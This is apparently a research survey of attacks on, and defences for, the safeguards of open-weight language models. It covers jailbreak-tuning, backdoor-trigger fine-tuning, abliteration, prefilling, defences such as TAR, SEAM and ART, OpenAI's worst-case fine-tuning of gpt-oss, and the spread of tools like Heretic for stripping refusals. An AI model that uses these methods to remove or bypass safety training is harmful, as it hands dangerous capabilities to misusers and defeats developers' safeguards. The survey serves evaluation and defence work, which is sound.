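The model's result is the highest StrongREJECT score among the trials that stay within the capability limit of a 10% relative drop on MMLU-Pro.

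Forty trials can still miss a rare weakness. If one configuration in 20 breaks a safeguard, 40 random trials have an 87% chance of finding one that does, but if only one in 100 does, the chance is 33%. A guided search should do better, but it can't find a weakness that depends on a setting it never varies, and TamperBench's search doesn't vary the length of the warm-up. Its results for TAR may therefore be too favourable.

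### Nine attacks on 21 models

The 21 models have between 0.6 billion and 8 billion weights. Most belong to the Llama, Qwen3 and Mistral families, and five are published versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a defence against attacks. For every model, at least one attack raised the StrongREJECT score above 0.74. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights had highest scores between 0.86 and 0.90.

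The table gives the average score for each malicious fine-tuning attack. All of them use 1,350 harmful requests with compliant answers.

| Attack | What is special about it | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak-tuning, competing objectives | Adds text that plays one of the model's aims against another | 0.84 |
| Full fine-tuning | Updates every weight | 0.82 |
| LoRA | Trains only small added matrices | 0.81 |
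| Jailbreak-tuning, backdoor | Adds a harmless-looking trigger phrase | 0.79 |
| Multilingual | Uses a French translation of the data | 0.76 |
| Jailbreak-tuning, style modulation | Adds a remark about the style of the conversation | 0.76 |

Jailbreak-tuning, which Murphy and colleagues introduced, combines fine-tuning with a prompt attack. The attacker adds the same jailbreak-style text to every training prompt, so the model learns to comply when that text is present. The competing-objectives version also starts every training answer with the same compliant sentence, which should work well if refusals depend mostly on the first few tokens of the answer. This version was the most harmful attack for 14 of the 21 models.

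On open-weight models, jailbreak-tuning leads well-tuned ordinary harmful fine-tuning by only 0.02 or 0.03. Murphy and colleagues designed jailbreak-tuning partly to get past a fine-tuning service's screening, so they mixed 2% harmful data into harmless data. Hossain and colleagues used only harmful data, because someone who holds the weights has no screening to get past.

In a side experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the amount of harmful data mattered more than the choice of optimizer. With 64 harmful examples, the best of 70 LoRA trials scored about 0.63. Adding other optimizers to the search didn't help, but using 3,000 examples raised the best score to around 0.70.

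### Does post-training help?

A base model has only learned to predict text. Developers then post-train it to follow instructions and, usually, to refuse harmful requests. Post-trained models resisted tampering better than base models in the Qwen3 family, but worse in the Llama family.

These are average scores after malicious attacks, from a small grading model trained to imitate StrongREJECT's scores. The main grader shows the same directions.

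| Model | Base version | Post-trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Llama 1B | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3B | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Llama 8B | 0.73 | 0.76 |

StrongREJECT scores refusal and answer quality separately, which helps explain the difference. After malicious attacks, the post-trained Qwen3-4B refused 15% of requests and its base version refused 9%. The post-trained model's harmful answers were also slightly less specific and convincing. Both versions of Llama 8B refused 10%, but the post-trained one wrote slightly better answers. Hossain and colleagues also read ten answers from each of several models. The Llama base models often continued the user's prompt instead of answering it, and they still did this to some extent after the attack.

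The post-trained Llama models were better at following instructions, including harmful ones, so their result doesn't mean that safety training made them easier to attack. Similarly, small models can look safer than they are because they give worse answers. Qwen3-0.6B-Base averaged 0.76 after malicious attacks and Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 0.84, but they refused about equally often, and the difference came mainly from the quality of their answers. The details of Qwen3's safety training are unknown, so it's hard to say why its refusals lasted a little better.

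### Models with 32 and 70 billion weights

Hossain and colleagues attacked two larger models with 30 trials per attack. The LoRA attack used only 64 harmful examples.

| Attack | Larger model | Score | Smaller relative | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | Qwen3-32B | 0.86 | Qwen3-8B | 0.81 |
| LoRA | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 0.93 | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.83 |
| Jailbreak-tuning | Qwen3-32B | 0.88 | Qwen3-8B | 0.89 |

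The two larger models gave at least as much harmful help as their smaller relatives. The higher scores may partly reflect better answers, as they do among the small models. TamperBench compares how harmful models become, so its results don't show whether larger models take more steps to attack. Two models are also a small sample, and the largest open-weight models have many times more weights than either.

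### What the capability limit changes

Optuna optimises only for a high StrongREJECT score, and without the limit it often selects settings that damage the model. For example, full fine-tuning cut Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score to 18%. Guessing would score about 10%, since most of the questions have ten options. A model may still write specific, convincing instructions after losing the ability to get them right.

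Across 48 pairs of model and attack, the change in MMLU-Pro score had a correlation of only −0.39 with the change in StrongREJECT score, so measuring harmfulness alone wouldn't reveal how an attack affects a model's general capabilities.

The limit is imprecise because Hossain and colleagues used only 140 MMLU-Pro questions. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scores about 45%, so a 10% relative drop is 4.5 points, or about six questions. The standard error of that score is about 4 points. Using the same questions before and after the attack removes some of this noise, but some damaged models will still pass by chance and some sound ones will fail.

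The attacks are probably weaker than they could be because the search applies the limit only at the end. It may use many of its 40 trials on settings that ruin the model. A search that used both scores from the start might find more harmful models within the limit.

### Twelve attempts at a defence

The five published defended models all derive from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Without a defence, that model averaged 0.85 after malicious attacks and reached at most 0.88. Hossain and colleagues also reimplemented seven defences, including two used in the published models, and applied each to three models. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

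| Defence | What it tries to do | Result after malicious attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ReFAT | Simulates, during training, the removal of the model's internal signal for refusal | Published model: no clear improvement |
| Circuit breaking | Disrupts the activations that lead to harmful answers | Published model: no clear improvement |
| LAT | Trains the model while an adversary disturbs its activations | Published model: no clear improvement |
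| Triplet (also called CRL) | Makes activations on different harmful prompts alike, so that the model can't answer in detail | Published model: average 0.85, highest 0.87 |
| TAR | Trains the model against simulated fine-tuning | Published model: highest 0.76; reimplementation: average 0.79 |
| Booster | Reduces what an attacker gains from one step of harmful fine-tuning | Average within 0.04 of undefended |
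| RSN-Tune | Trains refusals into neurons that matter for safety but not for general tasks | Average within 0.04 of undefended |
| SDD | Teaches irrelevant answers to harmful prompts, so that harmful fine-tuning damages the model | Average within 0.04 of undefended |
| CTRL | Rewrites training data into more predictable text | Average at least 0.70, with severe damage |
| T-Vaccine | Disturbs the activations of safety-relevant layers during safety training | Average at least 0.70, with severe damage |

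TAR's refusals lasted best. After malicious attacks, the published TAR model still refused 38% of requests, compared with 10% for the undefended model. But it scored only 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, the same as Qwen3-8B after unlimited fine-tuning had wrecked it. Allowing for answers in the wrong format raised the score to 24%, still far below the undefended model's 45%. The reimplemented TAR made no difference on the other two models.

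An earlier version of the study named Triplet as the leading defence. In the later version, Triplet lowered the average score after benign fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26 but did not change the average after malicious attacks. Triplet may have looked better in the earlier version because the jailbreak-tuning attacks there used data that was only 2% harmful.

The failures of the reimplemented defences are weaker evidence than those of the published models, because a new implementation can be faulty. Hossain and colleagues saw no benefit from RSN-Tune even against the benign fine-tuning it was designed for, but they saw no benefit with the original code either. CTRL and T-Vaccine cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 7% and 9%. Plain fine-tuning on CTRL's data, without the rewriting, lowered scores at least as much, so the cause is probably the data or the training settings.

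Default settings could also have weakened the defences. To check this, Hossain and colleagues searched for better settings for Booster and for a simplified TAR that simulates only one attack step. They tuned both against a weak LoRA attack of at most 64 steps, with 2% harmful data. On Qwen3-8B, tuning Booster cut the score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, tuning the simplified TAR cut it from 0.39 to 0.22. Against the full-strength attack, every version scored at least 0.82.

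Some of these methods could help a company whose customers upload harmless data with a few harmful examples mixed in. For open-weight models, Casper and colleagues suggest training defences against a wider variety of attacks, which might help them protect against new ones too.

### A model that destroys itself

Under a capability limit, an attack that ruins the model counts as a failure, and some defences are designed to make this happen. *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) introduced SEAM, a defence that makes harmful fine-tuning damage the model's general ability.

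Let g_harm be the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and g_good the gradient on harmless ones. An attacker's step moves the weights by −η × g_harm, where η is the learning rate. For a small step,

new loss on harmless answers ≈ old loss − η × (g_harm · g_good).

If the two gradients point in similar directions, their product is positive and the model gets better at both harmful and harmless answers. SEAM trains the model until the gradients point in opposite directions, which makes the product negative, so each harmful step raises the loss on harmless answers. SEAM also raises the loss on harmful answers, so that the attacker needs more steps and damages the model more in the process. It trains the model on refusals to keep it stable.

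The study's standard attack runs for 250 steps on 1,000 harmful examples. In one test, SEAM's training covered seven categories of harm and the attack used the others. In the table, a classifier scores "harmfulness", and "general ability" is an average over four benchmarks. The undefended Llama-2-7b model's general ability stayed between 49% and 52% throughout.

| Learning rate | Harmfulness, undefended | Harmfulness, SEAM | General ability, SEAM |
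|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 27.1% | 11.7% | 49.7% |
| 0.00005 | 78.5% | 1.5% | 47.7% |
| 0.00008 | 79.2% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| 0.0001 | 79.6% | 0.0% | 33.7% |
| 0.0002 | 77.5% | 0.0% | 26.6% |

Strong attacks ruined the SEAM model, as intended. The gentlest attack, in the first row, is more worrying because it narrowly succeeded under Wang and colleagues' rule, which counts a model as compromised if its harmfulness exceeds 10% while its general ability stays above 30%. Mixing in harmless data also prevented the collapse. When a fifth of the training data was harmful, the SEAM model kept its general ability and reached 9.5% harmfulness, compared with 76.6% for the undefended model.

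An attacker would look for settings between these extremes, strong enough to remove refusals but too weak to trigger the collapse. Wang and colleagues varied the learning rate, the optimizer and the amount of data, and tried several attacks adapted to SEAM, but they left for future work attacks designed to preserve general ability. TamperBench's search, with its capability limit, would be a good test of whether such settings exist. SDD, which relies on an idea similar to SEAM's, did not withstand that search.

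A second group has tested SEAM, though not against fine-tuning. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) trained their own SEAM and TAR models and often bypassed the refusals of both with methods that need no training.

### Other claims from 2025 and 2026

PATCHER, the defence that reuses simulated attacks, has the longest test among these newer methods. Its developers ran each main 2,000-step attack with five random seeds. PATCHER did much better than ordinary safety training against an attack that used the same collection of harmful data as PATCHER's own training. It gave little protection against an attack that used another collection, Toxic-DPO. The PATCHER model complied with 71% of requests after that attack, compared with 76% for the model with ordinary safety training.

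The size of PATCHER's advantage also depends heavily on the judge. Across three benchmarks, the main judge, Qwen3-Max, rated an average of 21% of the PATCHER model's answers as harmful, compared with 51% for the model with ordinary safety training. With four other language models as judges, the gap shrank from 30 percentage points to between 3 and 6. A student who labelled 650 answers by hand found 137 harmful ones, almost the same number as Qwen3-Max. This supports the larger gap, but only weakly, because one person did all the labelling.

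*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* also compares PATCHER with older defences. After the same attack, the TAR model complied with 91% of requests, far more than the model with ordinary safety training. The comparison may be unfair, because TAR normally starts from a model that already refuses harmful requests, and here it started from one with no safety training. The TAR model released by its developers complied with 81% of requests, compared with 91% for ordinary safety training on the same Llama model. No other team appears to have published a test of PATCHER.

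AntiDote, by Sanyal and colleagues, replaces the simulated attacker's training with a second network that learns to produce harmful LoRA add-ons directly, and trains the model to withstand them. The PATCHER paper describes AntiDote as designed mainly for LoRA-style attacks and does not include it in its comparison. LoX, by Perin and colleagues, needs no simulated attacker. It takes the change that safety training made to the weights and extends it in the same direction.

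New defences kept appearing in late 2026. *Fool's Gold* (2026) proposes deceiving attackers who try to remove a model's safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues had tried deception with false biology papers, but it often backfired. *SLDR* (2026) recovers selected layers and uses a routing mechanism inside the model.

Unlike most of these methods, the defence in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) is meant to stop a released model from acquiring a chosen ability through later training, even when the new data is clean and doesn't overlap with the data used to build the defence. Refusal tests can't measure whether this works. TamperBench can run knowledge tests such as WMDP, but its published comparison covers only refusals and leaves out filtered training data. Casper and colleagues note that no benchmark has yet thoroughly compared all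 the types of tamper-resistant unlearning.

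## Can a safeguard that survives fine-tuning still fall to cheaper methods?

Eight of the nine attacks in TamperBench train the model, and most defences against tampering are designed for attackers who do the same. TAR is designed to make fine-tuning fail, and SEAM is designed to make it ruin the model. A defence can do either without removing the harmful knowledge, so an attacker who can reach that knowledge without training may bypass the defence.

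Kuo and colleagues tested this in May 2026 with two well-known methods that need no training, abliteration and prefilling. Abliteration edits a model to remove the internal signal that leads it to refuse. In prefilling, the attacker writes the start of the model's answer.

SEAM's protection might not carry over to abliteration, because it depends on training steps that follow the gradient of the loss on harmful answers. Abliteration changes the weights without following that gradient, so there is no particular reason to expect SEAM's training to make the change destructive.

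### SEAM and TAR under the two attacks

In the main experiment, Kuo and colleagues applied SEAM and TAR to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested the resulting models on three collections of harmful requests. HarmBench's classifier judged the answers. The figures are attack success rates.

| Requests | Safeguard | No attack | Prefilling | Abliteration | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | Ordinary refusal training | 13% | 20% | 85% | 86% |
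| BeaverTails | SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% | 73% |
| BeaverTails | TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% | 28% |
| AdvBench | Ordinary refusal training | 5% | 10% | 97% | 99% |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 0% | 7% | 96% | 88% |
| AdvBench | TAR | 4% | 13% | 62% | 43% |
| HarmBench | Ordinary refusal training | 7% | 11% | 97% | 98% |
| HarmBench | SEAM | 1% | 10% | 93% | 87% |
| HarmBench | TAR | 29% | 27% | 33% | 38% |

The abstract summarises the results, including those for smaller models, as a rise in compliance from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. TAR is an exception on HarmBench because it complied with 29% of requests before any attack, about four times the rate of the model with ordinary refusal training.

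Abliteration worked almost as well on the model with SEAM as on the model without SEAM. After a single edit, the SEAM model's MMLU score fell only from 63.0% to 61.5%, well within the 10% loss that TamperBench allows.

TAR held up better, which Kuo and colleagues attribute to its simulated attacks. They also found that after abliteration, the TAR model's activations still separated harmful from harmless requests more clearly than the other models' did. But some of TAR's resistance may come from making the model less capable. The TAR model scored 47.4% on MMLU before any attack, compared with 68.0% for the undefended model, so it may have written fewer answers good enough for the judge to count as harmful. TAR's advantage also shrank on a small Gemma model, where abliteration succeeded 76% of the time with TAR and 93% without it.

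Kuo and colleagues trained both defences themselves. Their TAR used 4 to 16 simulated attack steps per round, while the original biosecurity version used 64. A TAR trained with more compute might do better.

### One attempt against 96

The abliteration figures are counted in a way that favors the attack. Kuo and colleagues edited the eight-billion-weight model using 96 different settings, and counted a request as a success if any of the 96 edited models gave a harmful answer. The "no attack" figures don't allow 96 attempts per request.

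More answers also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly flags one harmless answer in 300 and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in 96 answers is 1 − (299/300)⁹⁶, or 27%, which is about TAR's entire score on BeaverTails.

Kuo and colleagues also tested abliteration with fewer attempts. With one setting, chosen beforehand on separate requests, it still succeeded against SEAM 58% of the time on BeaverTails and 84% on AdvBench. On HarmBench it succeeded only 8% of the time, but trying five settings raised that to 90%. SEAM's failure is therefore not only a result of counting success over many attempts. Against TAR on BeaverTails, one chosen setting succeeded 6% of the time, barely more than the 5% with no attack.

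The TAR results are also uncertain because the paper reports two sets of figures for what appears to be the same full search. It gives 62% on AdvBench and 33% on HarmBench in one place, but 68% and 77% in another. SEAM's figures are the same in both places.

Prefilling adds at most nine percentage points in the table, but Kuo and colleagues used one generic opening for every request and expected a better one to do more. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) ran the largest study of prefilling so far, *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, and found that open-weight models, including recent reasoning models, remain highly vulnerable to it.

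*Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning*, apparently a shorter account of the same experiments as Kuo and colleagues', concludes that current defences still achieve only "shallow alignment". If "shallow" means that refusals depend on the first few tokens, the results for the larger models fit that conclusion only loosely, because supplying those tokens (prefilling) was much less effective than abliteration. On a small Qwen model with SEAM, by contrast, prefilling succeeded 34% of the time, abliteration 16%, and the two together 63%, so testing each method alone would have missed the worst result.

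### Training against abliteration

As a remedy, Kuo and colleagues propose abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which resembles TAR but simulates a different attack. During training, ART abliterates a copy of the model, computes a weight change that would make the copy worse at producing harmful answers, and applies that change to the original weights. It also trains the model on refusals.

On the small Gemma model, ART cut abliteration's success rate from 93% to 49%. Adding ART cut the rate from 80% to 64% for SEAM and from 76% to 55% for TAR. These reductions of 16 to 44 points are larger than the 10% to 20% in the abstract. However, the model with ART alone refused 11% of harmless requests, while the original refused none. Kuo and colleagues tested ART against the same kind of edit that it simulates. TAR's history is a reason to wait for other researchers to test ART with edits that its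 training didn't include.

### Do the defences keep their order?

In another experiment, Kuo and colleagues compared several defences on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct under both fine-tuning and abliteration. The table shows success rates on BeaverTails. One of the defences, Vaccine, disturbs a model's activations during safety training so that the model learns to tolerate such changes.

| Safeguard | After fine-tuning | After abliteration |
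|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 76.6% | 99% |
| RepNoise | 75.8% | 87% |
| SEAM | 73.4% | 98% |
| Vaccine | 56.8% | 79% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65% |
| SEAM and ART | 73.6% | 78% |
| TAR and ART | 43.0% | 67% |

The four defences built against fine-tuning rank in roughly the same order under fine-tuning and abliteration. Within that group, TAR and Vaccine swap first and second place, and SEAM and RepNoise swap third and fourth. ART moves much further, from last place overall under fine-tuning to first under abliteration. A developer who ran only one of the two tests would badly overestimate or underestimate ART, depending on the test.

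Abliteration beat fine-tuning in every row except ART's, but this doesn't show that abliteration is stronger in general, because the fine-tuning attack used a single configuration and 1,000 examples, only 100 of them harmful. In TamperBench, 40 trials per attack on purely harmful data got past every defence.

The choice of judge may affect the measured success rate as much as the defence does. Abliteration succeeded against TAR 83% of the time here but only 26% in the main experiment, though both used the same original model and the same source of requests. The two experiments used different judges, which probably explains much of the gap.

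A second study from 2026, *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, presented at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML, also tested training-free attacks. It covered Qwen3.5-9B, SafeLM-1.7B-Instruct (whose developers had built safety measures into its original training), and a one-billion-weight Llama model with a self-destructive safeguard. One attack combined a malicious system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message) with prefilling, and the other removed the refusal signal from the model's activations. Harmful responses rose substantially, even where the safeguard was meant to withstand harmful fine-tuning. Because each safeguard was in a different model, the study can't show whether defences rank differently under training-free attacks, and Kuo and colleagues' table is better evidence on that question.

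Safety measures in the original training may give some protection against abliteration. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining* (2025) abliterated ten models, seven of them from a project that had varied these measures. Models that relied only on refusal training were the most fragile. Models were partly robust when their developers had also filtered the data, rephrased harmful text and tagged it as harmful. This fits the idea that abliteration removes a model's tendency to refuse but leaves its knowledge intact, so a model with less harmful knowledge can reveal less of it afterwards.

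### The method people use

Abliteration is now the most common method used to make the altered models that people share openly. In May 2026, Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024, according to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report. It cites a finding by NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, that these models outnumber those altered by all other methods. Counts depend on what a search includes. Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, a study of models with modified safeguards, had already examined 8,608 repositories in 2025.

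With automated tools, removing safeguards takes little skill. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* describes how the Financial Times used a tool called Heretic to strip the guardrails from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware. The altered model answered questions about a poison, which the original had refused to do. The tool's developer, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, said he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. Google called abliteration "a known technical challenge facing all open models".

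Weidmann told the newspaper that people had used his software to make more than 3,500 models, which had been downloaded 13 million times. By the time he died in November 2026, he put the number of downloads at more than 100 million on Hugging Face alone, according to HeadTopics' *Heretic-Entwickler Philipp Emanuel Weidmann ist tot*, a summary of a German obituary. Both download figures are his own, and one person can download many models. The figures also don't measure how many users want to do harm. Some users make pornography, and others do security research or just dislike refusals.

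Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorist use of the internet, compared closed and open-weight models in a pilot benchmark. The abliterated models had almost no guardrails, according to CTC Sentinel (2026), the Combating Terrorism Center's journal.

Users no longer need their own hardware either. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* describes a company that lets customers use altered models, including a version of GLM-5.3, through a web browser. The company markets the service for cybersecurity work and had not yet introduced robust identity checks. Services like this weaken the argument that the cost of running very large models limits their misuse to well-resourced groups.

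If a defence stopped abliteration but not fine-tuning, people would probably go back to fine-tuning and share the results in the same way.

### What a combined test would include

Long fine-tuning tests are still necessary because they can recover knowledge that methods using less compute miss. Abliteration removes refusals, but a model that has undergone unlearning may fail to answer for some other reason. When Che and colleagues attacked such models, pruning, which needs no training, recovered far less knowledge than fine-tuning did. Some methods that need little compute can restore suppressed knowledge, as the start-of-text token did with the first TAR model, but testers can't rely on them.

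*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* recommends testing at three levels before release: prompts, internal representations and weights. Prompt tests would cover jailbreaks, malicious system prompts and prefilling with several different openings. Tests of internal representations would cover abliteration and other changes to activations. Weight tests would involve fine-tuning on both harmful and harmless data, with several seeds, a search over learning rates and schedules, and enough steps for the success curve to level off.

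The test should also combine attacks across levels, since two methods can succeed together when each fails alone. Examples include abliteration with prefilling, and fine-tuning with a relevant document in the prompt. The test would measure both compliance with harmful requests and dangerous knowledge, and check the model's capabilities after every attack.

It makes sense to run the quick attacks first. If a ten-minute edit can remove a refusal safeguard, the developer will learn little more of use from testing it against thousands of steps of fine-tuning. The longer tests become worth running if the safeguard survives the quick attacks.

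Testers should run every attack on an undefended version of the same model, with the same judge, and report how the success rate changes with the number of attempts. The unedited model should get as many attempts as the edited one. Otherwise nobody can tell how much of a rise from 5% to 26% comes from the edit and how much from making 96 attempts.

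## How do developers and governments use these tests when deciding on release?

A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights can ask how long its safeguards would last under tampering, which tests of TAR, filtered training data and newer defences are meant to measure. The developer can also assume that someone will remove the safeguards and ask how dangerous the model would be without them.

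It makes sense for developers to ask first how dangerous a model would be without its safeguards. If it could do little harm, they can release it even with weak safeguards. If it could do serious harm, they need safeguards that withstand fine-tuning, and current defences have mostly failed against well-chosen attacks.

### OpenAI's attempt to make its own model dangerous

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to train the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls this malicious fine-tuning. The researchers imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, good training software, relevant data and a computing budget of perhaps seven figures in dollars, but who could not build such a model from scratch. That budget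 is at least 5,000 times the estimated cost of the 10,000-step attack on the filtered models.

Most of the attacks described so far train a model to imitate fixed answers. Wallace and colleagues mainly used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, software scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its scores on general benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

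For biology, the team trained gpt-oss to use a web browser and gave it specialist data, including WMDP's biology and chemistry questions, which most other studies use to test models. The model was particularly weak at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so the team used o3, a closed OpenAI model, to insert errors into real protocols, then trained gpt-oss to spot them.

They then compared the result with a version of o3 that doesn't refuse and with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

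| Biology test | What it covers | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Written answers on the stages of creating a biological threat | Lower | No clear difference |
| Tacit Knowledge | Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Errors in laboratory protocols | Lower | Slightly higher than DeepSeek R1 |
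| TroubleshootingBench | Errors in protocols that are not online | Lower | Clearly higher |

On the first test, the released model scored 0% because it declined to answer, while the fine-tuned one beat the human experts' score of about 20%. Testing only the released version would therefore not have shown what it knew. The fine-tuned model still did worse than experts at debugging protocols. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, helped run four more tests, on which the model averaged about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points more than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

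Fine-tuning achieved much less in cybersecurity. The team trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which are puzzles solved by breaking into a system to find hidden text. Its score on a separate set of professional-level challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error. On five simulated networks, every model scored 0% unless it received hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so the attack had no refusals to remove. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but someone trying to stay hidden on a live system probably couldn't.

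### From the scores to a decision

Wallace and colleagues say these results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss. They assessed absolute risk, or how much harm the model could do, and marginal risk, or how much its release adds to what people can already download. For absolute risk, they compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below the "High" capability level in its internal rules. In biology, "High" means that a model can give novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was on the whole no better than o3. For marginal risk, they concluded that gpt-oss might add a little in biology but would not advance the frontier much.

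The marginal comparison probably overstates the risk gpt-oss adds, because the team didn't fine-tune the rival models. The absolute comparison could understate the model's risk. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited and their tools were simple, and that an attacker might gain more by training the model on the documents OpenAI had filtered out. The model may also have been only slightly below OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology. Less than three weeks before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI had published its safety report on ChatGPT Agent, which it treated as "High" in biology.

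Outsiders can't easily check how thoroughly the team trained the model, because Wallace and colleagues describe the training only at a high level, to avoid helping attackers, and set the attacker's limit in money, not steps. This matters most for the cybersecurity result, where a score that barely moves could mean that the model had reached its limit or that the training was poorly chosen. They tried several alternatives, including training on a stronger model's successful solutions, and none added more than four percentage points. Still, a company that wants to release a model has an incentive to accept a reassuring result. Publishing the number of steps and a curve that levels off would help other researchers judge the result and would help an attacker very little.

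The study also offers evidence on whether removing dangerous text from training data works. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of text from several biology collections in gpt-oss's training data. The team compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without that reduction, after training both to stop refusing. The two models did about equally well on biology. Casper and colleagues cite this as a case in which filtering was ineffective, but OpenAI also used a separate filter for hazardous text, and the comparison tests only the halving. A model trained on half the biology documents will probably still be exposed to most of the facts, so the result doesn't contradict O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, which removed nearly all the relevant documents.

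Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open-weight models could reach the "High" level if progress continues. They suggest that safe releases would then need new approaches, including methods that stop users from training a model to do certain tasks, and cite TAR as an example. Developers would again need to know how much fine-tuning a safeguard can withstand.

### Measuring what refusals hide

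OpenAI's test mixes two effects, since the fine-tuned model both refused less and knew more. Researchers at FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, designed *The Safety Gap Toolkit* to measure mainly the first. The software tests a model, strips its refusals by fine-tuning or abliteration, and tests it again. For each version, it calculates

effective dangerous capability = accuracy on WMDP × rate of compliance with dangerous requests.

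The safety gap is a model's score after its safeguards are stripped minus its score before. To measure compliance, the toolkit uses 1,111 questions that a language model wrote about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. For WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, it scores the answer letter the model rates most probable, so a model that would refuse to answer still gets a score for what it knows.

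In tests of Llama-3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion weights and Qwen-2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion, the gap between dangerous capability before and after stripping the safeguards grew with model size. This might happen even when safeguards are equally weak, because larger models can have more dangerous knowledge. In a hypothetical example, a small model answers 35% of WMDP questions correctly and a large one 75%, and stripping raises compliance from 10% to 90% in both. If dangerous capability is accuracy times compliance, the small model's rises from 0.035 to 0.315, a gap of 0.28, and the large model's rises from 0.075 to 0.675, a gap of 0.60.

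The value after stripping is more useful for release decisions than the gap. A knowledgeable model with no safeguards would be as dangerous as a stripped one, but its gap would be about zero because there is nothing to strip. The measure also overstates the capability of models with little relevant knowledge. A model that only guesses on WMDP but complies with every request scores about 0.25. And because the measure multiplies two separate averages, it doesn't show whether the answers to the dangerous questions are correct. FAR.AI's researchers call their measure a limited estimate. They know of no set of realistic dangerous questions with expert answers, and note that publishing one could itself be a security risk.

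The toolkit can strip the safeguards from models of up to about 300 billion weights on one server with eight H100 chips. That covers most of the models in this research but not the largest recent releases. For example, Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Kimi's launch post.

### What developers report

Few developers have published anything like OpenAI's study. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for the most downloaded language model from each of ten organisations, all released in 2025, and for six image and video generators commonly used to make deepfakes. OpenAI was the only developer to report tests under tampering. Six of the ten language-model developers mentioned removing unsafe material from their data, though some wrote no more than three sentences and some described only later stages of training.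 None of the 16 reports mentioned training for tamper resistance or releasing the model in stages.

Casper and colleagues warn that a developer may have run tests without mentioning them. But if those tests stay private, nobody outside the company can use them to judge a release. For example, FAR.AI's researchers note that Meta said it had assessed its Llama models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but did not publish its methods or results.

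Outside researchers can run tampering tests once the weights are public, as several did in April 2026 with Kimi K2.5, an earlier Moonshot model. Nexairi's *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* reports that the researchers found its dual-use abilities similar to those of two closed models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, but that it refused far fewer dangerous requests. Their work included a fine-tuning test that cost less than $500 in computing. Governments and the developer's next release team can learn about risks from the results of such a test, but the results come too late to affect the release itself. According to Casper and colleagues, several major developers don't consistently promise not to take legal action against good-faith safety researchers, and some use legal terms or technical obstacles to discourage them.

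### What the British and American institutes test

In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute called worst-case tests after adversarial fine-tuning "a crucial step for open-weight releases". Its safeguards researchers also named audits with full access to the model and filtering of training data as the two most important techniques for managing the risk. Two government assessments from July 2026 show that published practice is far from following that advice.

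The first assessment covers GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own servers, so it could have fine-tuned the model. However, it tested the safeguards only with prompts, and states that it did not test any version with its built-in safeguards removed. It describes the results as a lower bound, because abliteration and other methods can remove refusals. Z.ai had published no safeguard results of its own.

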